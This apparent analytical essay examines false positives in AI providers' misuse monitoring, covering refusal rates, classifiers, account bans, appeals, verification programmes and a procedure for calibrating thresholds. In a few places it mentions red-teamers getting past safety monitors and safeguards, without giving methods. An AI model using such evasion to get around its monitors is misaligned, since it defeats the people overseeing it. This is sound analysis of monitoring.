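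OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. In a biology test by the outside organisation SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The likelihood ratio of a refusal therefore fell from about 66 to 18. Astra stops more dangerous requests, but a refusal is now weaker evidence that a request was dangerous. This may be a good trade if a refusal only withholds an answer, but it is a worse one if a company also uses refusals to decide which accounts to investigate.

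OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company trained its Astra model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. These users can't get most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that Astra would normally give. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitoring systems also consider more context for these users.

A stricter setting lets OpenAI act on weak evidence without banning the account, but it can also make a mistaken flag harder to clear. If OpenAI wrongly treats a security researcher as high risk, the researcher gets more refusals for the same questions, and a monitor looks through more of their history. If OpenAI then counts those refusals or extra flags as new evidence, the account will look riskier because of the first mistake.

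### False alarms over a long session

Small error rates add up when a monitor checks every exchange. Suppose a monitor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each exchange, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags a harmless session at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

where n is the number of exchanges. For a session of 200 exchanges, this is 18%. To keep it below 1%, the rate per exchange would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Coding agents make long sessions common, because a single task may involve hundreds of steps.

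One solution is to act only after several flags. The table uses illustrative rates to compare an ordinary user with a security researcher whose exchanges are ten times as likely to cause a false alarm.

| | Ordinary user | Security researcher |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per exchange | 0.1% | 1% |
| At least one in 200 exchanges | 18% | 87% |
| At least three in 200 exchanges | 0.1% | 32% |

Requiring three flags almost entirely protects the ordinary user, but the researcher still has about a one-in-three chance of getting three. The researcher's risk of a flag per exchange is ten times the ordinary user's, but their risk of three flags is about 280 times as high. A strike system can therefore have a very low overall false positive rate while flagging many affiliates.

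In practice, errors aren't independent. A researcher who spends an afternoon on one piece of malware may well get a whole group of false alarms, all for the same reason. The ordinary user gets 0.2 false alarms per session on average. If they always came in groups of ten, only 2% of sessions would have any. Fewer people would be affected, but requiring three flags would not protect them.

Alfano and colleagues set their monitor's threshold for whole conversations because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. Their monitor is a *probe*, a small classifier that scores a language model's activations after every *token* (a word or part of a word). They set it to flag at most 5% of a group of difficult but harmless conversations. On new test data, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations.

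They also ran it on 3,217 harmless sessions between real programmers and coding agents, some about a million tokens long, and it flagged 18 (0.56%). Long sessions therefore need not produce the huge numbers of false alarms that the independent calculation suggests, at least in ordinary coding.

The results by session length are less certain. Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the probe flagged fewer than either of two alternative probes. Language models flagged even fewer, but they judged each session as a whole instead of scoring every token, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The group of longest sessions contained only 339 sessions. By the rule of three, even a monitor that flagged none of them could have a true flag rate as high as 0.9%. Alfano and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

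A false-positive rate of 0.56% is high when offenders are rare. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught 94% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.56% of the rest, 1.7% of the sessions it flagged would be harmful.

In the same study, the rate of flags varied widely with who was using the model. At the same setting, the probe flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions, about ten times the rate for coding sessions. Kimi K3, one of the language models tested as a monitor, flagged 2.9% of the questions but 0.03% of the sessions (one session). Because each question was a single request and a session could contain hundreds of exchanges, the gap per exchange must be much larger.

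The probe was also more likely to flag harmless passages when something harmful appeared elsewhere in the conversation. It flagged 21% of these passages, compared with 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless conversations. This may be partly because the probe retains information from earlier text, which can raise its scores for later passages. But when Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages, many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed, so some of these apparent false positives were probably correct.

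### How Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts

Some misuse is invisible in any single conversation. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account.

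In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of ordinary customers might write something similar. The evidence of misuse was that variations of the prompt appeared tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic traced the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. It attributed each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence". DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems. Several different kinds of evidence are a much stronger basis for linking accounts than several connections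 through the same router.

But strong evidence that a laboratory ran a campaign isn't equally strong evidence about every account in the network. The laboratories bought access through *proxy services*, which resell Claude to many customers. One proxy ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A programmer who bought cheap access through it could unknowingly share an account, a payment card or an internet address with a laboratory. This is the problem of hubs again, except that this hub's operator mixed the traffic on purpose.

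The programmer might still be breaking Anthropic's rules by using resold access, in which case closing the account could be justified. But it would be a mistake to label the programmer a distiller and then use the account to train a classifier or look for more accounts.

Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the 24,000 accounts it linked to the campaigns belonged to people outside them. It also doesn't describe how it checked the weaker links or say whether any account holders appealed. These omissions don't show that it made many mistakes. The report was meant to expose the campaigns, and publishing details of the checks could help the next group evade those checks.

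Two of Anthropic's responses could also affect innocent people. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often came through these routes. Innocent students therefore share a sign-up route with offenders. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. This can help them catch a group that moves between services, but if an indicator is a shared proxy address, the same innocent customers could come under suspicion at several companies.

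### A mistaken suspension at Google

A mistake on one service can also affect a person's other linked services. On 28 November 2026, a software developer posted that Google had banned their account while they were completing an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Millions of people saw the post, and some developers said they would not use Google's AI models with their main accounts. Google restored the account within a day.

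*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called a developer's suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI use. Google blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. The report doesn't suggest that Google had linked the developer to an offender, but the case shows why an error about a linked account can do so much harm. The same login may control someone's email, photos and documents, and their means of recovering passwords for other services.

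Another developer described a similar chain that began with an attempt to pay for fried chicken by phone. Google froze the developer's payments account, which stopped their advertising income and suspended their YouTube channel's earnings. The developer did not report losing the whole Google account, although many people who shared the story assumed they had.

Google says that when someone misuses its Gemini models or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. It also promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. Both measures limit the harm from a false positive, but neither makes one less likely. Sharma points out that the first developer had a viral post and a direct contact at Google DeepMind, while most people have only an appeal form.

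### Who gets blocked

Misuse classifiers most obviously affect security professionals. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026 after a government-ordered suspension, it published a list of the cybersecurity work its classifiers were meant to block.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware delivery | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, developing exploits | Blocked until Anthropic can verify users better |
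| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Many requests allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Meant to be allowed |

Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do high-risk dual-use work in their daily jobs, and that its legitimacy depends on who does it and with whose permission. A classifier often can't determine either from the conversation alone.

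Whether such a block is a false positive depends on what the company is trying to find. If a penetration tester asks for an exploit, the classifier is right to label the request high-risk dual use, but the flag would be wrong as evidence that the tester is an attacker. Anthropic defines false positives for Fable 5.1, a later version, as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Blocking the penetration tester doesn't count as a false positive under that definition. A company using it could report very few false positives while blocking many innocent professionals. If it also added every flag to an account's history, those professionals would accumulate strikes for doing their jobs.

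Some blocks are clearly mistakes. In June, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

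According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The blocks affected both professional scientists and people who wanted help understanding symptoms or lab results. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

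Two months after launch, Anthropic removed roughly 85 of every 100 biology blocks. Some of the remaining 15 probably also affected innocent people, because the classifier still blocked dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The overall trigger rate doesn't show differences like these. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also doesn't mean that less than 5% of users encountered a block. Suppose 3% of sessions concerned biology and the safeguards triggered in all of them, while they triggered in 1% of other sessions. The average would be just under 4%, even though the model would be useless to biologists. This hypothetical is consistent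 with what Anthropic reported.

A hidden block removes one of a company's ways of discovering mistakes, since the user may assume that the model simply gave a poor answer and not complain. Anthropic's Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against some requests related to developing advanced language models. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in June that the company had decided to stop hiding them. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden ones could be narrower and produce "very few false positives", but called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff".

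### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts every six months. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (January 2026) with the July 2026 figures mentioned in the first section.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
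| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In between, for the first half of 2025, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals.

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient, or the mix of bans may have changed. Anthropic bans accounts for being created in unsupported countries as well as for repeated misuse, and errors about a user's location may be easier to correct than errors about their intentions.

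The 42,000 overturned bans in early 2026 are 0.37% of all bans in that period. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably far too high, because someone who ran hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But 0.37% could be too low, since some innocent people give up and reviewers may reject valid appeals. The counts also don't show how many accounts Anthropic closed because of links to other accounts.

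### Why the companies favour recall

Both companies openly accept these errors. OpenAI says it "put safety first by optimizing for high recall" in GPT-5.3-Codex's monitors, even though they would sometimes block low-risk use. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless so that a dangerous one is less likely to get through, which it calls a *safety margin*. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

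AI companies accept false positives mainly because a missed request can do far more harm than a wrongful block. Anthropic argues that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, while a harmless user whose request triggers the classifier still gets an answer from another capable model. If a missed request did 1,000 times as much harm on average as a wrongful block, it would make sense to block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Right at that cutoff, about 999 out of 1,000 blocks would be mistaken.

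The margin also gives some protection when a safeguard fails, because someone who gets past the edge of a wide margin may reach only material that was probably harmless anyway. Another reason for the wide margin is speed. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months, so it released the model to other users while it improved the classifier.

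These are good reasons to block an answer temporarily, especially when the user is told and a weaker model takes over. They are much weaker reasons for a ban, which does more harm to an innocent user and often prevents no more damage than blocking the dangerous request would have. A ban is easier to justify when someone keeps trying, because the safeguards may eventually fail.

High recall can also make real attackers harder to find. OpenAI warns that false positives add work for its automated systems and human reviewers, and can delay the discovery of malicious users. Blocking defenders can also weaken security, because a company that can't use the model to test its own systems may leave a flaw open until an attacker finds it.

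### Verification programmes

The companies accommodate professionals by verifying who they are. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak access, individuals verify their identity and organisations apply for their teams. When OpenAI introduced the programme with GPT-5.3-Codex, the programme covered work such as penetration testing, vulnerability assessment, malware analysis and cryptographic research. Members get more help with dual-use work, but OpenAI still monitors them, and those who repeatedly ask for harmful actions can lose access.

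For Astra, OpenAI compared its normal safeguards with Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for verified defenders.

| Share of defensive tasks completed | Normal safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building a demonstration exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra could clearly do most of this work, so when it failed, the safeguards had usually stopped it. The results also show how much it matters to classify each person correctly. A defender whom OpenAI has verified can complete 92% of the exploit demonstrations, while an equally innocent defender without access can complete almost none.

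Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and others in related fields. Members of the life sciences program can use several Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful cybersecurity model when Fable 5 launched, and gave access only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI's equivalent programme for biology accepts organisations, which must show who they are and how they want to use the model.

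A verification programme uses evidence that a conversation can't provide. A request for an exploit looks the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or a criminal, but a contract with the bank makes it much less likely that the sender is a criminal. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could still pass its checks, and for Astra it also considered the risk that someone might take over a trusted user's account. Daybreak Blue members therefore have to switch on stronger account security.

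The programmes work best for people with an employer, a recognised qualification or official papers. Individuals can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, but OpenAI is opening it in phases and restricts access in places it considers high risk. An innocent freelance researcher in one of those places may have no way to prove their innocence. Not joining is also weak evidence of guilt, because many innocent people will never apply. Some value their privacy, and others rarely ask about security.

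## How to calibrate a screen for AI misuse

A provider can decide how likely it must be that someone is an offender before it takes each kind of action, and it can measure how often it is wrong, but it can't eliminate all false positives. Most of the steps below use figures from earlier ones, so their order matters. All figures about the provider are still illustrative.

| Step | What supports it |
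|---|---|
| Correct scores for the base rate | Mathematical proof, and experiments with much more common positives |
| Set a threshold for each action | Mathematical proof, but the costs are judgements |
| Require independent evidence | Bayes' rule, and an experiment with radiologists |
| Stop reviewers copying the score | Experiments, mostly in medicine, teaching and visual search |
| Use verification and appeals as evidence | Reasoned proposal |
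| Publish error rates | Reasoned proposal, with a parallel in laboratory medicine |

None of these experiments involved people who review accounts for AI misuse.

### Correct the scores for the base rate

Like the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, a screen trained on too high a proportion of offenders gives scores that are too high. Suppose staff clear 300 randomly chosen accounts, and the provider trains a model on these and its 300 known offenders. Half of the training accounts belong to offenders, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 of all accounts.

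Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction, which doesn't require retraining. Let p be the model's score, t the share of offenders in the training data and π the base rate. Then

corrected probability = (p × π/t) / (p × π/t + (1 − p) × (1 − π)/(1 − t))

The same correction in odds is

corrected odds = odds from the score × (prior odds in the population / prior odds in the training data)

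A score of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 9,999 in the population. The corrected odds are therefore 999 to 9,999, or a probability of about 9%.

Because the provider doesn't know the base rate, it should work with a range. It might estimate from an audit of flags that there are between 500 and 1,800 offenders, but that estimate would leave out kinds of offender the provider has never caught, so the table uses a wider range.

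| Model's score | If there are 500 offenders | If there are 1,000 | If there are 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 99.99% | 33% | 50% | 83% |

Saerens and colleagues also estimate the base rate from the scores. Their algorithm starts with the training base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as its new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on a neural network whose training data were half positive. When 10% of the test cases were positive, the algorithm's average estimate was 14.7%, while the older method of adjusting the number of flags gave 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the algorithm's estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true base rate. But an error of 4.7 percentage points is far too large for the provider, so an audit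 is a better way to estimate the base rate when offenders are this rare.

The correction assumes that the offenders in the training data are typical of all offenders, and that the innocent people are typical of all innocent people. Training on a list of easily caught offenders breaks this assumption, as does adding extra affiliates without giving each one less weight.

The correction also requires the model's scores to be accurate for its training conditions. A model trained on only 600 accounts can't reliably tell 99% from 99.99%, and the table shows how much that difference matters. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula and noted that one common type of classifier tends to rank cases correctly but gives scores much too close to 0 or 1. The provider should therefore compare its corrected scores with audit results.

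### Check calibration separately for affiliates

Scores can match the audits on average and still be badly wrong for affiliates. Affiliates are innocent by definition, so the provider can't check calibration among them alone. It has to check calibration among everyone with a trait common among affiliates, including any offenders.

In the earlier three-group example, the screen flagged 900 offenders, 10,000 affiliates and 4,975 other innocent people. Suppose all the flagged affiliates and 200 of the flagged offenders use professional security tools, and none of the other innocent people do.

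| Flagged accounts | Offenders | Innocent people | Share who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use security tools | 200 | 10,000 | 2.0% |
| Don't use them | 700 | 4,975 | 12% |
| All | 900 | 14,975 | 5.7% |

If the model gave every flagged account a score of 5.7%, an overall audit would find it perfectly calibrated. But that score would be almost three times the actual risk for people who use security tools, and less than half the actual risk for the others. The provider can fix this by auditing the two groups separately and adjusting each group's scores to match its audit results. However, an offender who learns about the adjustment could start using security tools to get a lower score.

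### Set a threshold for each action

The right threshold depends on what the provider plans to do. Let p now be the corrected probability that an account belongs to an offender. C_fp is the cost of acting against an innocent person, and C_fn is the cost of failing to act against an offender. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_fp, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_fn. The provider should act when

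p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Elkan gives a more general version of this rule and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a developer can use this threshold without further tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative. The provider should therefore correct the scores first.

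C_fn should count only the harm that the action would prevent, which depends on what the provider would otherwise do. The table therefore compares taking each action with stopping at the action listed above it. One unit is the harm done by a needless review.

| Action | Extra harm if the person is innocent | Extra harm prevented if they are an offender | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
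| Temporary block on risky requests | 20 | 500 | 3.8% |
| Permanent ban | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Police report | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |

A ban prevents little extra harm because the provider can keep the temporary block in place during the review and ban the account if the review confirms misuse. If the provider compared a ban with doing nothing, the threshold would appear to be only 29%.

Of 1,000 people who each have a 5% probability of being offenders, 50 are offenders and 950 are innocent. Temporarily blocking all of them would prevent 25,000 units of harm and cause 19,000. Banning them as well would prevent another 5,000 but cause another 285,000. Reporting them all to the police would prevent 12,500 but cause 4.75 million.

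Separate calibration also matters because it can change which threshold an account meets. At 5.7%, every flagged account would qualify for a temporary block. The corrected score for people who use security tools is 2.0%, so they would qualify only for a review.

The provider can use the same model for every action. Elkan argues that changing the mix of training examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and using the resulting probabilities to make each decision.

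The amount of human involvement can also depend on the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three levels, in which a person approves every decision, watches and steps in when necessary, or only sets goals and reviews overall results. It recommends choosing the level based on the stakes. The provider could let its system impose temporary blocks while staff watch for problems, but require a person to approve every ban. OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "relatively coarse-grained".

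### When a missed offender could cause a catastrophe

Some people would object that the table's figures for harm prevented are far too low for the worst kinds of misuse. If an offender might help to cause a pandemic, even a tiny probability that someone is an offender could justify drastic action. Multiplying all of these figures by 100 would lower the threshold for a ban from 75% to 2.9%, so the provider should ban someone who has a 5% probability of being an offender.

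The objection's arithmetic is right, but mild, reversible actions can provide much of the benefit of a ban. If a review takes three days, a fully effective block prevents as much harm during those days as a ban would. Suppose the stakes are multiplied by 100, but a better block reduces the extra harm a ban would prevent from 100 units to one. The threshold for a ban would then return to 75%.

This reply depends on the block working. Testers working for OpenAI spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex and found six techniques that worked on all six of their test requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. If a provider expects someone to get around a block on risky requests, it can suspend the whole account until the review ends. This harms an innocent person more than a partial block would, but much less than a permanent ban would.

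Restricting an account doesn't take back answers the user already has, so it may not stop someone who seems about to hurt people. In that case, a police report could prevent far more harm than the table assumes and be justified well below 95%.

But a provider that acts on very small probabilities will soon be acting against everyone. If C_fn were 10,000 times C_fp, the threshold would be about 0.01%, which is the base rate, so even an average customer would meet it. If the provider could justify an action against an average customer, such as filtering dangerous requests, it should apply that action to all customers.

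### Require evidence that the screen didn't use

The provider needs more evidence than the first flag before it bans anyone. Suppose it runs a second check on all 15,875 flagged accounts. A check based on conduct, such as trying stolen passwords or sending malware to a computer without its owner's permission, upholds the flag for 90% of the offenders, 5% of the affiliates and 1% of the others. A check that reuses evidence of association, such as a shared hosting company, upholds the flag for the same shares of offenders and others but for 80% of the affiliates.

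| Accounts still flagged | Offenders | Affiliates | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second check | 900 | 10,000 | 4,975 | 5.7% |
| After the conduct-based check | 810 | 500 | 50 | 60% |
| After reusing association | 810 | 8,000 | 50 | 9% |

The conduct-based check has a likelihood ratio of 18 for distinguishing offenders from affiliates, while the other check has a ratio of only about 1.1. The provider can find out which kind of check it has by running it on affiliates whom the screen flagged and staff then cleared. Out of 300 such affiliates, the conduct-based check would uphold about 15 flags and the other check about 240.

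The 60% is still an average of two different groups. If the conduct-based check catches offenders equally well whether or not they use security tools, 180 offenders and 500 innocent people remain among those who use the tools. About 26% of that group are offenders, compared with 93% of the rest. If a provider banned everyone who remained, nearly three-quarters of the security-tool users it banned would be innocent.

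People find it hard to avoid counting the same evidence twice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it.

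Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall. The radiologists also treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. The provider's reviewers could make a similar mistake if the screen flagged an account for questions about malware and they then treated those same questions as further grounds for suspicion.

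A screen that requires evidence of conduct will miss some offenders, especially in distillation campaigns, where the links between accounts may be the main evidence. In those cases, the provider can require several different kinds of link, but it should still test whether innocent customers of the same proxy service also have them.

### Stop reviewers from copying the score

After the conduct-based check, 810 offenders and 550 innocent people go to human reviewers. If the reviewers confirm 90% of the offenders and 10% of the innocent people, 93% of the resulting bans will be correct. If they trust the screen too much and instead confirm 60% of the innocent people, the share of correct bans falls to 69%. Among people who use security tools, it falls from 76% to 35%.

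This tendency to defer to a machine is called *automation bias*. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) had 214 university teachers mark the same paper after seeing a made-up report on how much of it AI had written. Teachers who saw 7% gave the paper an average of 73 out of 100, while those who saw 87% gave it 61. When the 87% report also highlighted four unremarkable sentences in red, the average fell to 52.

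Teachers reasonably suspected AI use when a detector reported 87%, but they also gave the paper lower marks for its logical structure, which was the same whoever had written it. The experiment used only one paper and two extreme scores, so a more typical score might have much less influence.

The effect can be large among professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones.

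Experience sometimes gives much better protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI's false alarms reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 out of 30 to 7. Very experienced readers called 19 unremarkable with or without the AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported a study in which radiologists also handled false alarms well, although they spent less time looking at them.

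These results support hiding the score until the reviewer has made a first decision, though this won't remove the bias completely. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before seeing an AI's opinion and could then change their minds. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. When it was right, overall accuracy rose by 13.4 points, so never showing the score would also lead to some mistakes. The provider could record the first decision and send the account to a second reviewer whenever the first reviewer switches from innocent to guilty after seeing the score.

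Warning reviewers that the screen can be wrong isn't enough. The EU's AI Act requires human overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on a system's output, but awareness may not change what they do. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified pictures of cells with a simulated AI that was wrong about one kind of picture. They made mistakes on 35% of those pictures without a warning and 32% with one, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the error rate was 24% without it and 15% with it.

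Staff can also absorb a model's bias over time. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) told 46 members of the public that dengue fever was very rare in Europe, then had them diagnose patients with help from an AI. About 90% of one AI's training cases were dengue. People working with this AI diagnosed dengue more and more often, even before seeing its advice. Most of them had become reluctant to change their answers to match the AI's, so distrusting a model may not stop people from picking up its bias. The provider's reviewers might start to see ordinary security work as a sign of misuse.

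### Mix in known cases and allow enough time

Reviewers may also behave differently when offenders are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one but no less able to tell targets from other things. This reluctance increased more when they learned after each image whether they had been right. Small studies tended to find the strongest effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

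This would lead the provider's reviewers to miss offenders. But Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments where people sorted ambiguous items without feedback, and put more borderline items into a category as it became rarer. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, notes that rarity can push people in either direction. Account reviewers also sort many ambiguous cases with little reliable feedback, so the provider can't assume that they will err towards judging users innocent.

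The team running the screen can measure which way its reviewers err by mixing in accounts already known to be innocent or offending. Known-innocent affiliates are particularly useful. If a reviewer sees 200 of them over several months and confirms 20 as offenders, that reviewer's false positive rate on such cases is about 10%. The test works only if reviewers can't tell which accounts are the known ones.

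Mixing known offenders into the cases under review can also help reviewers miss fewer of the others. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays that always contained a T, and showing people where it was, helped them find more of the Ts in the original displays with no significant increase in false alarms. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the added ones. The experiment didn't include ambiguous cases or test known-innocent examples, so using such examples to make reviewers more careful is still only a proposal.

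Reviewers also need enough time to overrule the screen. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring an algorithm were *less* likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. A reviewer with 20 seconds per case, as one officer reported for Lavender, has little chance of doing better. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 1,360 accounts left after the conduct-based check would take 680 hours, about half the 1,320 hours needed to spend five minutes on each of the original 15,875 flags.

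### Use identity verification as evidence

Proof that someone works in security can help clear them. Suppose 60% of the innocent people the screen flags have verified their identity and profession, compared with 2% of the offenders it flags. If a flagged account has a 5.7% probability of belonging to an offender, verification lowers that probability to 0.2%, and the lack of verification raises it to 13%.

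The second adjustment is unfair to people who can't easily verify. If only 10% of innocent independent researchers verify, the estimate for an independent researcher who hasn't should rise from 5.7% to only 6.1%. The provider should therefore count missing verification against someone only to the extent that innocent people in the same position usually have it.

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), access varies by applicant. Individuals need a paid plan and can apply only for the lowest of three tiers, while organisations can apply for all three. Anthropic also considers the laws and risks where an organisation operates, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By 15 December 2026, members of the lowest tier must adopt phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys, the codes that let software connect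 to the models.

These rules are about how much access is safe to give, and there are good reasons for them. A government could force a company to hand over its access, for example, and a stolen account could be dangerous. But failing to meet the rules is weak evidence that someone has misused a model.

### Treat appeals as a low estimate of error

Successful appeals reveal mistakes that the provider would otherwise miss, but they usually understate the total. If reviewers overturn only wrongful bans, then

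reversals / bans = share of bans that are wrong × share of wrongly banned people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Suppose the provider bans the 784 accounts its careful reviewers confirmed, 55 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly banned people appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the provider will overturn about ten bans. Its reversal rate will be 1.3%, although 7% of its bans were wrong. Some offenders may also win their appeals, which would raise the reversal rate.

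The provider can better estimate how often it bans innocent people by reopening a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. It should do this separately for different groups, because some innocent people, such as students who study malware on their own, find it much harder to win an appeal. If the provider looked only at reversals, it could wrongly conclude that it rarely bans these people by mistake.

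Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal and read the accused person's explanation before seeing the score. The accused person also needs to know roughly what they are accused of, because they can answer "You used stolen passwords on 3 May" but not "our systems detected a violation".

Appeals also need a deadline. The 5% threshold for a temporary block is based on the block doing 20 units of harm to an innocent person. A block that lasts for months may do nearly as much harm as a ban, and the threshold would then be too low. One safeguard is to make every block expire unless a reviewer renews it.

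### Publish error rates for each action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that people who review only overall results need a record of what a system did, as well as what it predicted. If the provider temporarily blocked the 1,360 accounts that its conduct-based check upheld and then banned 784 of them, it could publish both numbers.

| | Temporary block | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
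| Accounts affected | 1,360 | 784 |
| Precision | 60% | 93% |
| False positive rate among affiliates | 1% | 0.1% |
| False positive rate among other innocent people | 0.0005% | 0.00005% |
| Reversals on appeal | – | 10 |

The overall false positive rate for temporary blocks would be 0.0055%, but one in 100 affiliates would be blocked by mistake. Precision and false positive rates would have to be estimated from audits, so the provider should publish margins of error with the estimates.

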